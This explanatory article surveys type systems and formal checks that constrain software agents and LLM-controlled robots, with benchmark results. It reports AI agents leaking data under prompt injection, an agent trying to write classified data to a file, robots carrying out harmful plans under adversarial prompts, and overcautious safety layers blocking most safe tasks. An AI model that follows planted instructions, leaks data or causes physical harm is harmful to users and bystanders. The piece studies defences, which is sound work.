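Risk-aware causal gating controls which tools an agent can see, but not what the agent puts in a message once it has permission to send one. ELBA and TACIT, two systems for software agents, use types to control both. They also let the model write complete programs, with loops and functions of its own, instead of choosing one tool at a time. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could cause an effect outside the permitted set or break the library's rules about which data may go where.

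### A bibliography without invented entries

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, introduce ELBA with an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry must come from DBLP, an online database of computer science publications. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what effects a piece of code may have, and a small library gives it three operations:

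| Operation | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `dblpSearch` | A search phrase | Returns identifiers of matching papers |
| `dblpFetchBib` | An identifier | Returns the paper's entry, with the type `Trusted Bib` |
| `appendToBibFile` | A `Trusted Bib` | Adds the entry to the bibliography file |

Suppose the user wants the earliest paper on differential privacy. In simplified form, the model might write:

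```
do papers  <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   entries <- mapM dblpFetchBib papers
   appendToBibFile (earliest entries)
```

The program searches the database, fetches every matching entry and adds the oldest one to the file. The model itself wrote the function `earliest`, which compares the years.

The library's first safeguard is an effect type. Haskell's ordinary file and network operations have the type `IO`, while the library's three operations have their own type, `BibIO`. ELBA accepts only programs of type `BibIO`, and an `IO` operation can't run inside one. If the model's program calls `writeFile`, Haskell's standard function for writing files, the compiler rejects the whole program.

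The effect type alone would not keep out invented entries, because the model could make one up and pass it to `appendToBibFile`, which is permitted. The second safeguard is an *abstract data type*, a type whose internal structure the library hides. Agent code can get a `Trusted Bib` only by calling `dblpFetchBib`, and can pass it around but not alter it.

Conventional tools could give the same guarantee by combining the last two operations into one that fetches an entry and writes it straight to the file. The model would then have to read the entries itself to find the earliest, instead of leaving that to a line of code.

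The types don't guarantee that the program works. If the search finds nothing, `earliest` has no entries to choose from and may crash. A Haskell program can also run forever, unlike the scripts in Dungeon Crawl Infinite. And an entry can be genuine but unrelated to the user's topic.

Zhou and colleagues gave 100 bibliography tasks to ELBA and to an ordinary agent with a web search tool, both using Claude Sonnet 5. They counted a citation as invented if its authors, year or identifier were wrong. The ordinary agent invented 19 of its 1,002 citations, and ELBA invented none of its 925. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of types, because the ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory. A simple tool that copied entries from DBLP would probably have prevented the same errors. The ordinary agent also made about four times as many calls to the model and used 65 times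 as many input tokens as ELBA, presumably because it read material that ELBA's programs processed without showing it to the model.

### Switching off unsafe features

These guarantees fail if a program's type can omit some of its effects. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function runs an `IO` operation and gives the result a type with no effects. Library authors sometimes need it, but an agent could use it to hide a file deletion in a function that appears to do only arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues therefore rely on Safe Haskell, a subset of the language that excludes such features.

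Scala 3, the language TACIT uses, has similar loopholes. A type cast makes the compiler treat a value as if it had another type, so the compiler could accept a function that can write to a file as one that can't. Reflection finds and runs code by name while the program is running, when the compiler can no longer check it. Scala's *Safe Mode* bans both, along with several other features. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* describes this mode as experimental and intended for code from agents and other untrusted sources.

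Some library code needs the banned features for harmless purposes, such as caching results. A developer can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, which makes it available to agents without the usual checks. One example from Scala is a mail function that asks the user for confirmation before sending. If the developer forgot to include the confirmation step, the compiler would not detect the omission. The software company VirtusLab points out that agents can't be allowed to use this label themselves, because they could then approve their own code.

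### Agents that call other agents

An ELBA program can call the model again and pass on what it has found. For example, the bibliography agent might look at one search result, then call a second agent to refine the search or write the entry. The second agent's program must also have the type `BibIO`. The first agent can impose a stricter type, such as a plain number, which rules out all effects, but it can't impose a looser one.

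Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all correctly typed programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, checks the code's type and returns nothing if the check fails. For agents that call other agents, they use induction on the depth of the calls. A call at depth zero returns nothing, and a call at depth *n* + 1 can make only calls at depth *n* or less.

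The proof doesn't assume that the model is honest, but it does assume that the library's types express the right rule. If `appendToBibFile` accepted ordinary text, a program could pass the type check and still fill the file with invented papers.

### Why TACIT rejects a file write

Two permitted operations can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a company's contracts and to send requests to a web service. A sandbox or a plain list of effect codes would have to allow both operations, so neither would stop the agent from sending the contracts to the web service. Preventing this requires rules about where data may flow.

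Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built TACIT to enforce such contracts. It uses capabilities, the unforgeable values that code must hold to perform an effect. Scala's *capture checking* adds to each value's type a list of the capabilities that the value can reach, called its *capture set*. Suppose `f` is a capability for writing to a file:

| Function | Type | Capture set |
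|---|---|---|
| `s => s.length` | `String -> Int` | Empty |
| `s => f.write(s)` | `String ->{f} Unit` | `f` |

The first function takes a text and returns its length. The second writes the text to the file and returns nothing useful, which Scala calls `Unit`. A function with an empty capture set is *pure*, meaning it can calculate a result but can't write, print or send anything.

TACIT wraps sensitive data in a container called `Classified`. The agent's program can't open the container. It can only pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result in a new container. The type of `map` requires the function to be pure.

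If `secret` is a classified text, `secret.map(s => s.length)` compiles and produces a classified number. In `secret.map(s => f.write(s))`, the function's capture set contains the file capability `f`, but `map` requires an empty set, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. Moving the write into a helper function would not change this, because any function that uses the helper also has `f` in its capture set. In one recorded run, an agent tried to write classified recommendations to a file in this way, and the compiler reported that the file capability "cannot flow into capture set {}".

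Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. A program requests access to a folder for one block of code. It can't return a function that uses the folder afterwards, because that function's capture set would include a capability that no longer exists. Other limits apply while the program runs. For example, if the program tries to open a file outside the folder, TACIT's library stops it with an error.

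### Working with text the agent can't read

The agent's model usually runs on another company's servers, so TACIT keeps classified text away from it. When a program prints a classified value, the user sees the real text, but the agent receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

A second model, which the user trusts and may run locally, can process the text. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, the agent writes a program that passes the contract to the trusted model. The summary comes back in a `Classified` container, and the user can read it but the agent can't. The container persists through the conversation, so the agent can later compute the summary's length without seeing the result. But the agent also can't tell when the trusted model has written a poor summary.

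For this to be secure, Odersky and colleagues need to trust:

- the Scala compiler, including capture checking and safe mode
- TACIT's library and anything developers add to it
- the software that runs the compiled program
- the second model, if there is one

The agent's model, all the code it writes and any text from outside can be hostile. TACIT's reusable library has only about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is a large program. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own proof. The compiler also can't check whether the trusted model's server stores what it receives. Operators have to classify the right files, because TACIT gives the agent any other file in the folder as ordinary text.

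### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including confidential documents and passwords for online services. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. The injections included instructions hidden in project files, fake system messages and false claims that the secrets were only test data. In 11 more trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these requests asked for secrets outright, and six pretended to come from someone with authority.

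Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as ordinary text. The table shows how many trials leaked a secret:

| Trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with types | Without | MiniMax M2.5, with types | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with injections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Share of all 131 without a leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |

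Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. For MiniMax, the difference on those requests is too large to be chance, but with a sample of only 11, its true leak rate on similar requests could be anywhere from about 40% to over 90%. Sonnet's two leaks and MiniMax's three from injections are too few to show much on their own.

The overall percentages also depend heavily on the mix of trials. If malicious requests and injections had counted equally, MiniMax's score without types would have been about 62% instead of 91.6%.

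If the compiler and library are correct, no program can leak classified data through the channels they cover, so the trials behind the 100% scores mainly test whether the implementation matches the design. On their own, 131 trials without a leak would be compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%.

Sonnet and MiniMax both completed more of the legitimate tasks with types than without. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. Odersky and colleagues suggest that, without types, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection, so its improvement probably doesn't mean that types made it more capable.

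Odersky and colleagues also acknowledge several things that TACIT doesn't prevent. A program can do something permitted but wrong, such as summarizing the wrong contract. It can also leak information through timing if its running time depends on a secret's content. External commands are a bigger gap, because the type system can't control a separate program once an agent has started it. TACIT then depends on its list of permitted commands, and the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

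### LACUNA: programs with gaps for the model to fill

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project by members of the TACIT team, puts the model's code inside a larger program. The developer leaves a *typed hole*, a gap labeled with a task and the type of result it needs. When the running program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks that code as if a developer had written it there, so it can use only the variables and capabilities available at that point. If those don't include a network capability, the code can't use the network.

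The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose an account holds 100 and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns the text "remaining: 50". The second line has the wrong type, so neither line runs, and the balance stays at 100 while the model tries again. A system that checked types only during execution could subtract the 50 before finding the error, and then again on the next attempt.

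This protects only against errors that the compiler can detect. If a program passes the check and then fails halfway because a server doesn't respond, its earlier changes remain. RunbookFX handles this with types that require a way to undo changes.

The model's code can contain further gaps, which makes work with classified data more flexible. In TACIT, the agent writes the function for `map` without seeing the secret, so the function has to be fixed in advance. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, and a trusted local model can fill it after reading the secret. The code that fills the gap must still be pure. The types don't limit how deeply gaps can nest, so developers need to set a maximum.

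### CaMeL: tracking data while the program runs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, controls the flow of data with a special interpreter instead of a compiler. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, its planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from outside text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

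Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address, and then send Bob a message about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the planning model never sees the post. The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The label shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy can block the message. But that policy would also block a message to Bob's real address if the address came from the same channel.

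*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design mathematically and proves that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

Odersky and colleagues criticize CaMeL because its restricted Python doesn't let agents define their own functions, while TACIT accepts nearly all of Scala. They add that CaMeL can't require a piece of code to be pure, and that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. The last criticism applies if the agent shows a result and the conversation continues, a case that TACIT's containers handle. It doesn't apply within a single plan, because CaMeL's interpreter keeps the values away from the planning model.

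Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated. In its example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. All three use CaMeL, but the third treats the whole request as trusted, so its planning model follows the planted instruction and also emails the data to an outsider.

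Their solution is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the new method. The weakness appears to be rare in their benchmark. The new method reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

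CaMeL checks its policies only as the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to check every path through the plan beforehand. For example, if a policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the extension can find a path that skips the approval and have the planning model fix it. Because the extension simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

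AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives agents banking, office, Slack and travel tasks and plants instructions in the data they read. TACIT and LACUNA have both run it with the two models from CaMeL's evaluation. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed:

| Model and type of task | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office | 53.8 | 50.5 | 56.3 |
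| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| o4-mini-high, office | 81.4 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's results comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair for most of the table, but with o4-mini-high TACIT completed far fewer office and Slack tasks than CaMeL. CaMeL's 1.4% on travel tasks with Gemini is so far below its other results that it probably reflects some specific incompatibility.

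Out of about 1,900 attacks on each system, one succeeded against CaMeL, one against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. TACIT's failure was arguably a scoring error. An attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues regard LACUNA's failures as consistent with a general limit of the method, which can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs.

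ELBA handles this kind of task with LIO, an existing Haskell library that controls the flow of information. Each running program has a label that summarizes everything it has read. If the program reads an untrusted web page, its label changes, and LIO blocks any action that requires more trusted data. A program can have a second agent with its own label do the reading and return the result in a sealed container, much as in TACIT. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the second agent can use tools, within the limits of its label.

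On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without attacks, ELBA completed 37 of 84 attempts across four models with these rules on, and CaMeL completed 20. With the rules off, ELBA completed 64 and CaMeL 61. The rules therefore greatly reduced completions for both systems, but less for ELBA. Each system has its own rules, so differences in strictness may explain part of the gap.

CaMeL's results also vary with the set-up. When Zhou and colleagues tested it under attack with rules on, it completed only 21% to 29% of Slack tasks, well below the figures in the table above, even though the test used newer models.

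None of the benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded against either system in Zhou and colleagues' tests, even with the rules off. AgentDojo's original attacks thus reveal little about defenses for current models. To create a harder test, Zhou and colleagues forced ELBA's agents to obey every planted instruction that reached them, and ran each model 735 times with and without the rules:

| Model | Successful attacks, rules off | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on |
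|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 67% | 40% |

With the rules on, no attack succeeded. The benchmark flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs because an agent had visited a particular web page, but Zhou and colleagues checked each one and found that no agent had broken the rules. The share of tasks completed fell by about 23 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a large loss to accept for full automation. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such rules instead to select which actions need a person's approval, so that people don't have to review the rest.

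### The cost of writing typed programs

Rules about data explain much of that loss, but writing in a strict language could have a cost of its own. Odersky and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured it by comparing typed programs with ordinary tool calls. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, and Odersky and colleagues also used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

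| System and model | Tasks | Tool calls | Typed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
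| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | τ²-bench, four domains | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, four domains | 33.2 | 29.1 |

TACIT's small gains on τ²-bench are consistent across three models and two kinds of task. Odersky and colleagues attribute them to the clearly structured results and the compiler's error messages. But they did not compare TACIT with programs in an untyped language such as Python, so some of the gain may come from writing programs at all. The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five problems out of 300, which could be chance.

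These tests also leave out TACIT's main restriction, which is on classified data. None of the functions in its published airline and retail interfaces returns such data, so the agent could read everything. The AgentDojo version classified emails and Slack messages, and TACIT fell furthest behind CaMeL there with o4-mini-high. VirtusLab warns of the same problem, since an agent is useful largely because it can read things.

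LACUNA's result is less encouraging. It solved 76.0% of tasks, 14 points below ordinary tool calls, or about 55 fewer tasks out of 392. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless describe its result as "on par". The gap was widest in retail, where LACUNA solved 58.8% and tool calls 80.9%. They also report that LACUNA answered 27.1% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, and conclude that type checking did not reduce accuracy there. That conclusion lacks support because they give no result for the same model without type checking.

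The difference between TACIT and LACUNA suggests that how much types hinder a model depends less on the types themselves than on what the model has to write. In TACIT's τ²-bench runs, at most 8% of programs needed a retry, and usually one was enough. In LACUNA, the compiler rejected 22% of DeepSeek's code for retail tasks, where each program had to combine tool results, company policy and everything from earlier turns. It rejected only 3% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code in retail but 89% in the telecom tasks, where most of the model's turns made no progress. The two teams also used different models and settings, which may explain some of the difference.

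Zhao and colleagues expect better prompts or training on typed code to narrow the gap. ELBA's results with newer models partly support this. Its agents averaged 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a program that passed the type check. ELBA still took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again after reading new data, while CaMeL's planning model writes a single plan at the start.

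## Robots with a fixed set of skills: when permitted actions cause harm

The compilers in ELBA and TACIT can enforce a rule about data because everything the rule mentions appears in the program. A robot's actions are harder to check because the harm they do depends on the object, the place and the people nearby. In many robots, a language model plans by calling *skills* from a short list, such as going somewhere or picking something up, and separate software moves the machine. These skills are the robot's effect vocabulary, and a plan can be dangerous even if every call in it is valid.

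### The same two skills in two rooms

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot with nine skills: walk, grab, touch, open, close, switch on, switch off, put in and put on. A simulator rejects any call that fails its preconditions. To grab an object, for example, the robot must be near it and have empty hands. The preconditions cover only physical possibility, not safety.

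Suppose someone asks this robot to clear a bottle of pills off the floor, and the model plans `grab(pills)` and `puton(pills, low_table)`:

| | Study | Playroom |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the room | Two adults | A toddler |
| `grab(pills)` | Robot is near the pills with empty hands: allowed | The same |
| `puton(pills, low_table)` | Robot holds the pills near the table: allowed | The same |
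| Result | A tidy floor | Pills within the toddler's reach |

Removing "put on" from the vocabulary would make the robot nearly useless, and a ban on putting pills on tables would also block the harmless plan. The contract needs a condition that takes the toddler into account.

Current models often overlook such dangers while controlling a robot. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, gave twelve models a small set of motion commands and 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction would always cause harm, so the only safe response was to refuse. Across the models, 37.4% of runs ended in harm. The rate was 49.7% when only the image showed the danger, such as a cat in the path of a microwave door the robot had to close, and 25.2% when the original instruction stated it.

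The table shows five of the models. In the remaining runs, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
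| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

The models usually recognized the danger when asked about it, but in about half of the harmful runs they never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Harm was most common in tasks like the one with the pills. When the instruction was to put medicine or a cleaning product near food, a baby or a kitten, 61.1% of runs ended in harm.

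The prompt for controlling the robot did not mention safety. Adding a reminder that the people and animals were living beings lowered the overall harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. The simulator can't represent burns or poisoning, so Chang and colleagues counted a run as harmful when it reached a dangerous arrangement, such as medicine beside a baby.

### From safety rules to temporal logic

RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots, generates conditions that depend on the scene. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

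1. Before the robot starts, its designers supply a description of its skills and some general rules in English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot explores, it builds a *scene graph*, which lists places and objects and records which places connect and which objects are accessible from each place.
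3. A language model reads the rules and the graph, reasons step by step and writes conditions for this scene. It is separate from the planner and never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it out of a condition.
4. A conventional program joins the conditions with "and" and converts them into an *automaton*, a state machine that reads a plan one action at a time.
5. The program runs the proposed plan through the automaton. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the program rejects the plan and enforces the safety conditions instead.

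The conditions use *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. `G` means "always", `F` means "eventually", `!` means "not" and `->` means "implies". RoboGuard's own robot can navigate, map and inspect but has no skill for moving objects, so these two conditions apply its method to the robot with the pills:

- `G(!puton(pills, low_table))` means that the robot never puts the pills on the low table. The model should write this for the playroom but not for the study.
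- `G(switchon(stove) -> F(switchoff(stove)))` means that whenever the robot switches on the stove, it later switches it off.

The automaton for the stove needs two states, "stove off" and "stove on", and only "stove off" is accepting. A plan to switch on the stove, grab a pan and put it on the burner ends in "stove on", so the program rejects it. If the plan also switches off the stove at the end, it passes. It would still pass if the robot spent an hour in another room before switching off the stove, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

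RoboGuard writes new conditions as the scene graph changes. In one test, the robot was told to find a person and drive into them. The graph contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, the model wrote a condition against going to that place, and the program blocked the collision.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan meets the generated conditions, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee covers only what the conditions specify, as with the invariants in the game with the flask of cold fire. If the model omits the condition about the pills, the robot can leave them beside the toddler without violating any condition.

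### How well RoboGuard works

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten phrasings of each in three kinds of simulated environment. The planner, based on GPT-4o, refused almost all plain requests, so most of the tests used adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's training to refuse. The most effective of these led the robot to carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. In the hardest setting, the rate with RoboGuard was 5.2%. On a real robot, all of the adversarial prompts worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it.

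RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks, but there were only ten per type of environment, and they included easy requests such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. Each check took one language model call and about 4,330 tokens.

Other researchers have found higher rates of harm. Taheri and colleagues tested RoboGuard on its own benchmark and on 97 longer requests, most of which hid a harmful step among legitimate ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 300 dangerous household tasks, with risks including fire, electric shock and poisoning. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RoboGuard would authorize 100 unsafe commands.

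| Test | Harmful without a safety layer | Harmful with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Taheri and colleagues, RoboGuard's benchmark | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| Taheri and colleagues, longer requests | 100% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Obi and colleagues, unsafe commands authorized | Not measured | 39% |

The last figure is the least fair to RoboGuard, which checks plans rather than commands. The household tasks probably better indicate how it would perform on a robot with hands. Manipulating objects creates many more kinds of danger than driving around an office, and three general rules may not lead the model to identify all of them.

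Wang and colleagues also report that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the dangerous runs, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Even if it had stopped the other 18%, and all of those would have caused harm, the harm rate would still have been about 30%. Their count of interventions may leave out plans that RoboGuard sent back for revision.

RoboGuard also interfered more with safe tasks in these tests. Safe runs took 2.77 times as long with it, and in Obi and colleagues' test it authorized only 62 of 83 safe commands.

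### Successors

RoboGuard judges a plan as a whole, which works badly when a request is only partly legitimate. It handled only 16.5% of the longer requests correctly, mostly because a correct response meant doing the safe part and leaving out the rest. Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph for such requests. A model splits the request into parts, judges each in the context of the whole, and forms a goal from the legitimate ones. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans, checking the result at every stage. The model that judges a plan doesn't see the planner's arguments for it, so those arguments can't persuade it to approve a dangerous plan.

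RuleGraph handled 83.5% of the 97 longer requests correctly and let no harmful plan through. With a sample of that size, the true rate of harmful plans getting through could still be about 3%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a separate set of safe ones. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the separate plans with a single plan for all the rules, two harmful plans got through and the share of correct responses fell to 67.0%.

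*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that checks each action just before the robot performs it. A model writes a short piece of code based on the scene, for example to test whether the robot is holding a knife, and a conventional program runs it. The check would allow the robot to switch on a microwave with food inside, but not one with a metal fork inside.

In its developers' tests, RoboSafe lowered the share of dangerous tasks that the robot carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%. The robot still completed 89.0% of safe tasks, compared with 96.2% without RoboSafe. Wang and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark and found a similarly low rate of harm, 5.8%, but RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe tasks. The robot completed only 11.3% of them, compared with 64.8% without a safety layer. They attribute this to oversensitive checks. The two teams used different planning agents, which may account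 for some of the disagreement, but a developer would need to repeat the test on the intended robot before relying on the 89% figure.

Obi and colleagues leave less of the decision to a model. Their system, SafeGate, uses a model to list possible hazards based on the task, the surroundings and the user. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it, then applies fixed rules to authorize the command, reject it or ask a question. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate won't authorize the command until the user adds one.

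SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. For ambiguous commands, such as bringing someone a bottle with unknown contents, the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate did this in only 28.3% of cases, while GPT-4o with a suitable prompt did so in 91.3%. However, GPT-4o also did not immediately authorize nearly half of the safe commands. Obi and colleagues supplied both the original templates and the benchmark, so SafeGate might miss more hazards in a home they hadn't considered.

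### Hazards from combinations of calls

A robot can also cause harm through a series of actions that are each safe alone, much as two valid rules can conflict in IF:CARGO. Opening a medicine cabinet and walking to another room are both harmless, but a robot that does one after the other may leave the medicine within a child's reach. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the risks of software agents likewise come less from individual tool calls than from how the calls combine.

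Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, but the email reveals the reason. Listing events and sending email are both permitted, and the harm comes from passing data from one to the other, as with the company contracts that TACIT protects.

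To find such hazards in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. It looks for harmful interactions among parts that may all be working correctly. The table applies their steps to the calendar agent and to the invented robot:

| Step | Calendar agent | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| List the people involved | The user and other attendees | The parents and the toddler |
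| Identify what they value | Privacy | The toddler's health |
| Turn each value into a possible loss | A leak of private information | Poisoning |
| Find behavior that could cause the loss | Putting private details in an email | Leaving the medicine cabinet open |
| Write a requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user agrees | The robot closes the cabinet after opening it |
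| Write a condition that software can check | No email contains data that is private to its recipient | `G(open(cabinet) -> F(close(cabinet)))` |

Software outside the agent would then enforce the conditions. It would block some combinations of calls, require others, allow known safe ones automatically and ask the user about uncertain cases. For the calendar agent, this depends on tools labeling their data as private or public, which they generally don't do today.

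Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using an analysis program that searched every sequence of calls up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a leak when there were no conditions and none when the conditions applied. The search doesn't cover longer sequences, which a proof by induction would, and the real tools might behave differently from the model. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would enforce the conditions on a working agent.

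For the robot, this kind of analysis has an advantage over RoboGuard because people write the condition about the cabinet once, so a model doesn't have to generate it for each new scene. But people have to identify the hazard first, and models also do poorly at this when the danger depends on order or timing. In *RoboSafe*'s tests on longer tasks with such dangers, the system raised the share of plans that met the safety requirements from 10.0% to only 36.7%.

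### Can a model be trusted to write the check?

One objection to these systems is that having a model write the safety conditions brings back the uncertainty that a fixed vocabulary is meant to remove.

RoboGuard's failures support this. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past it to a wrong or incomplete condition. One such plan would have left an oven running with its door open. The model had written `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbids switching the oven off, when it should have forbidden switching it on, and the program enforced the condition as written.

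The quality of the conditions also depends on which model writes them and whether it reasons step by step. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed this reasoning, the rate of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, RoboGuard's failure rate on its own benchmark rose from 5.7% to 10.0%.

The best reply is that developers can test the check separately. The model that writes the conditions has a narrower job than the planner, and its output is short enough for an engineer to read and notice an error such as "never switch off the oven". Software could also test the conditions, before the robot moves, on plans already known to be safe or unsafe. In the playroom, the conditions should reject a plan that puts pills on the low table and accept one that puts them in a locked cabinet.

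*EMBGuard* (2026) applies this kind of separate testing to another safety layer. It scores that layer's judgment at each step of a task, then measures how the layer's mistakes affect the planner's next action.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge single actions from an accurate written description of the scene. Half of the 1,000 cases were safe and half unsafe. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, caught 91.8% of the unsafe actions and correctly approved 93.4% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but approved only 77.3% of the safe ones. Chang and colleagues' figures for recognizing danger don't measure this kind of overcaution. They asked the models only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

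Small error rates also add up over a long plan. If a check passes each safe action 93.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass every step of a safe 20-step plan only about a quarter of the time. Ordinary steps are probably easier to judge than Farag and colleagues' cases, which they selected for variety, but accumulated errors may help explain why RoboSafe, which checks every action, blocked so many safe tasks. Good judgment of single actions didn't guarantee good planning. Qwen3-32B produced plans that were both safe and successful for at most 31.3% of household tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 78.2%.

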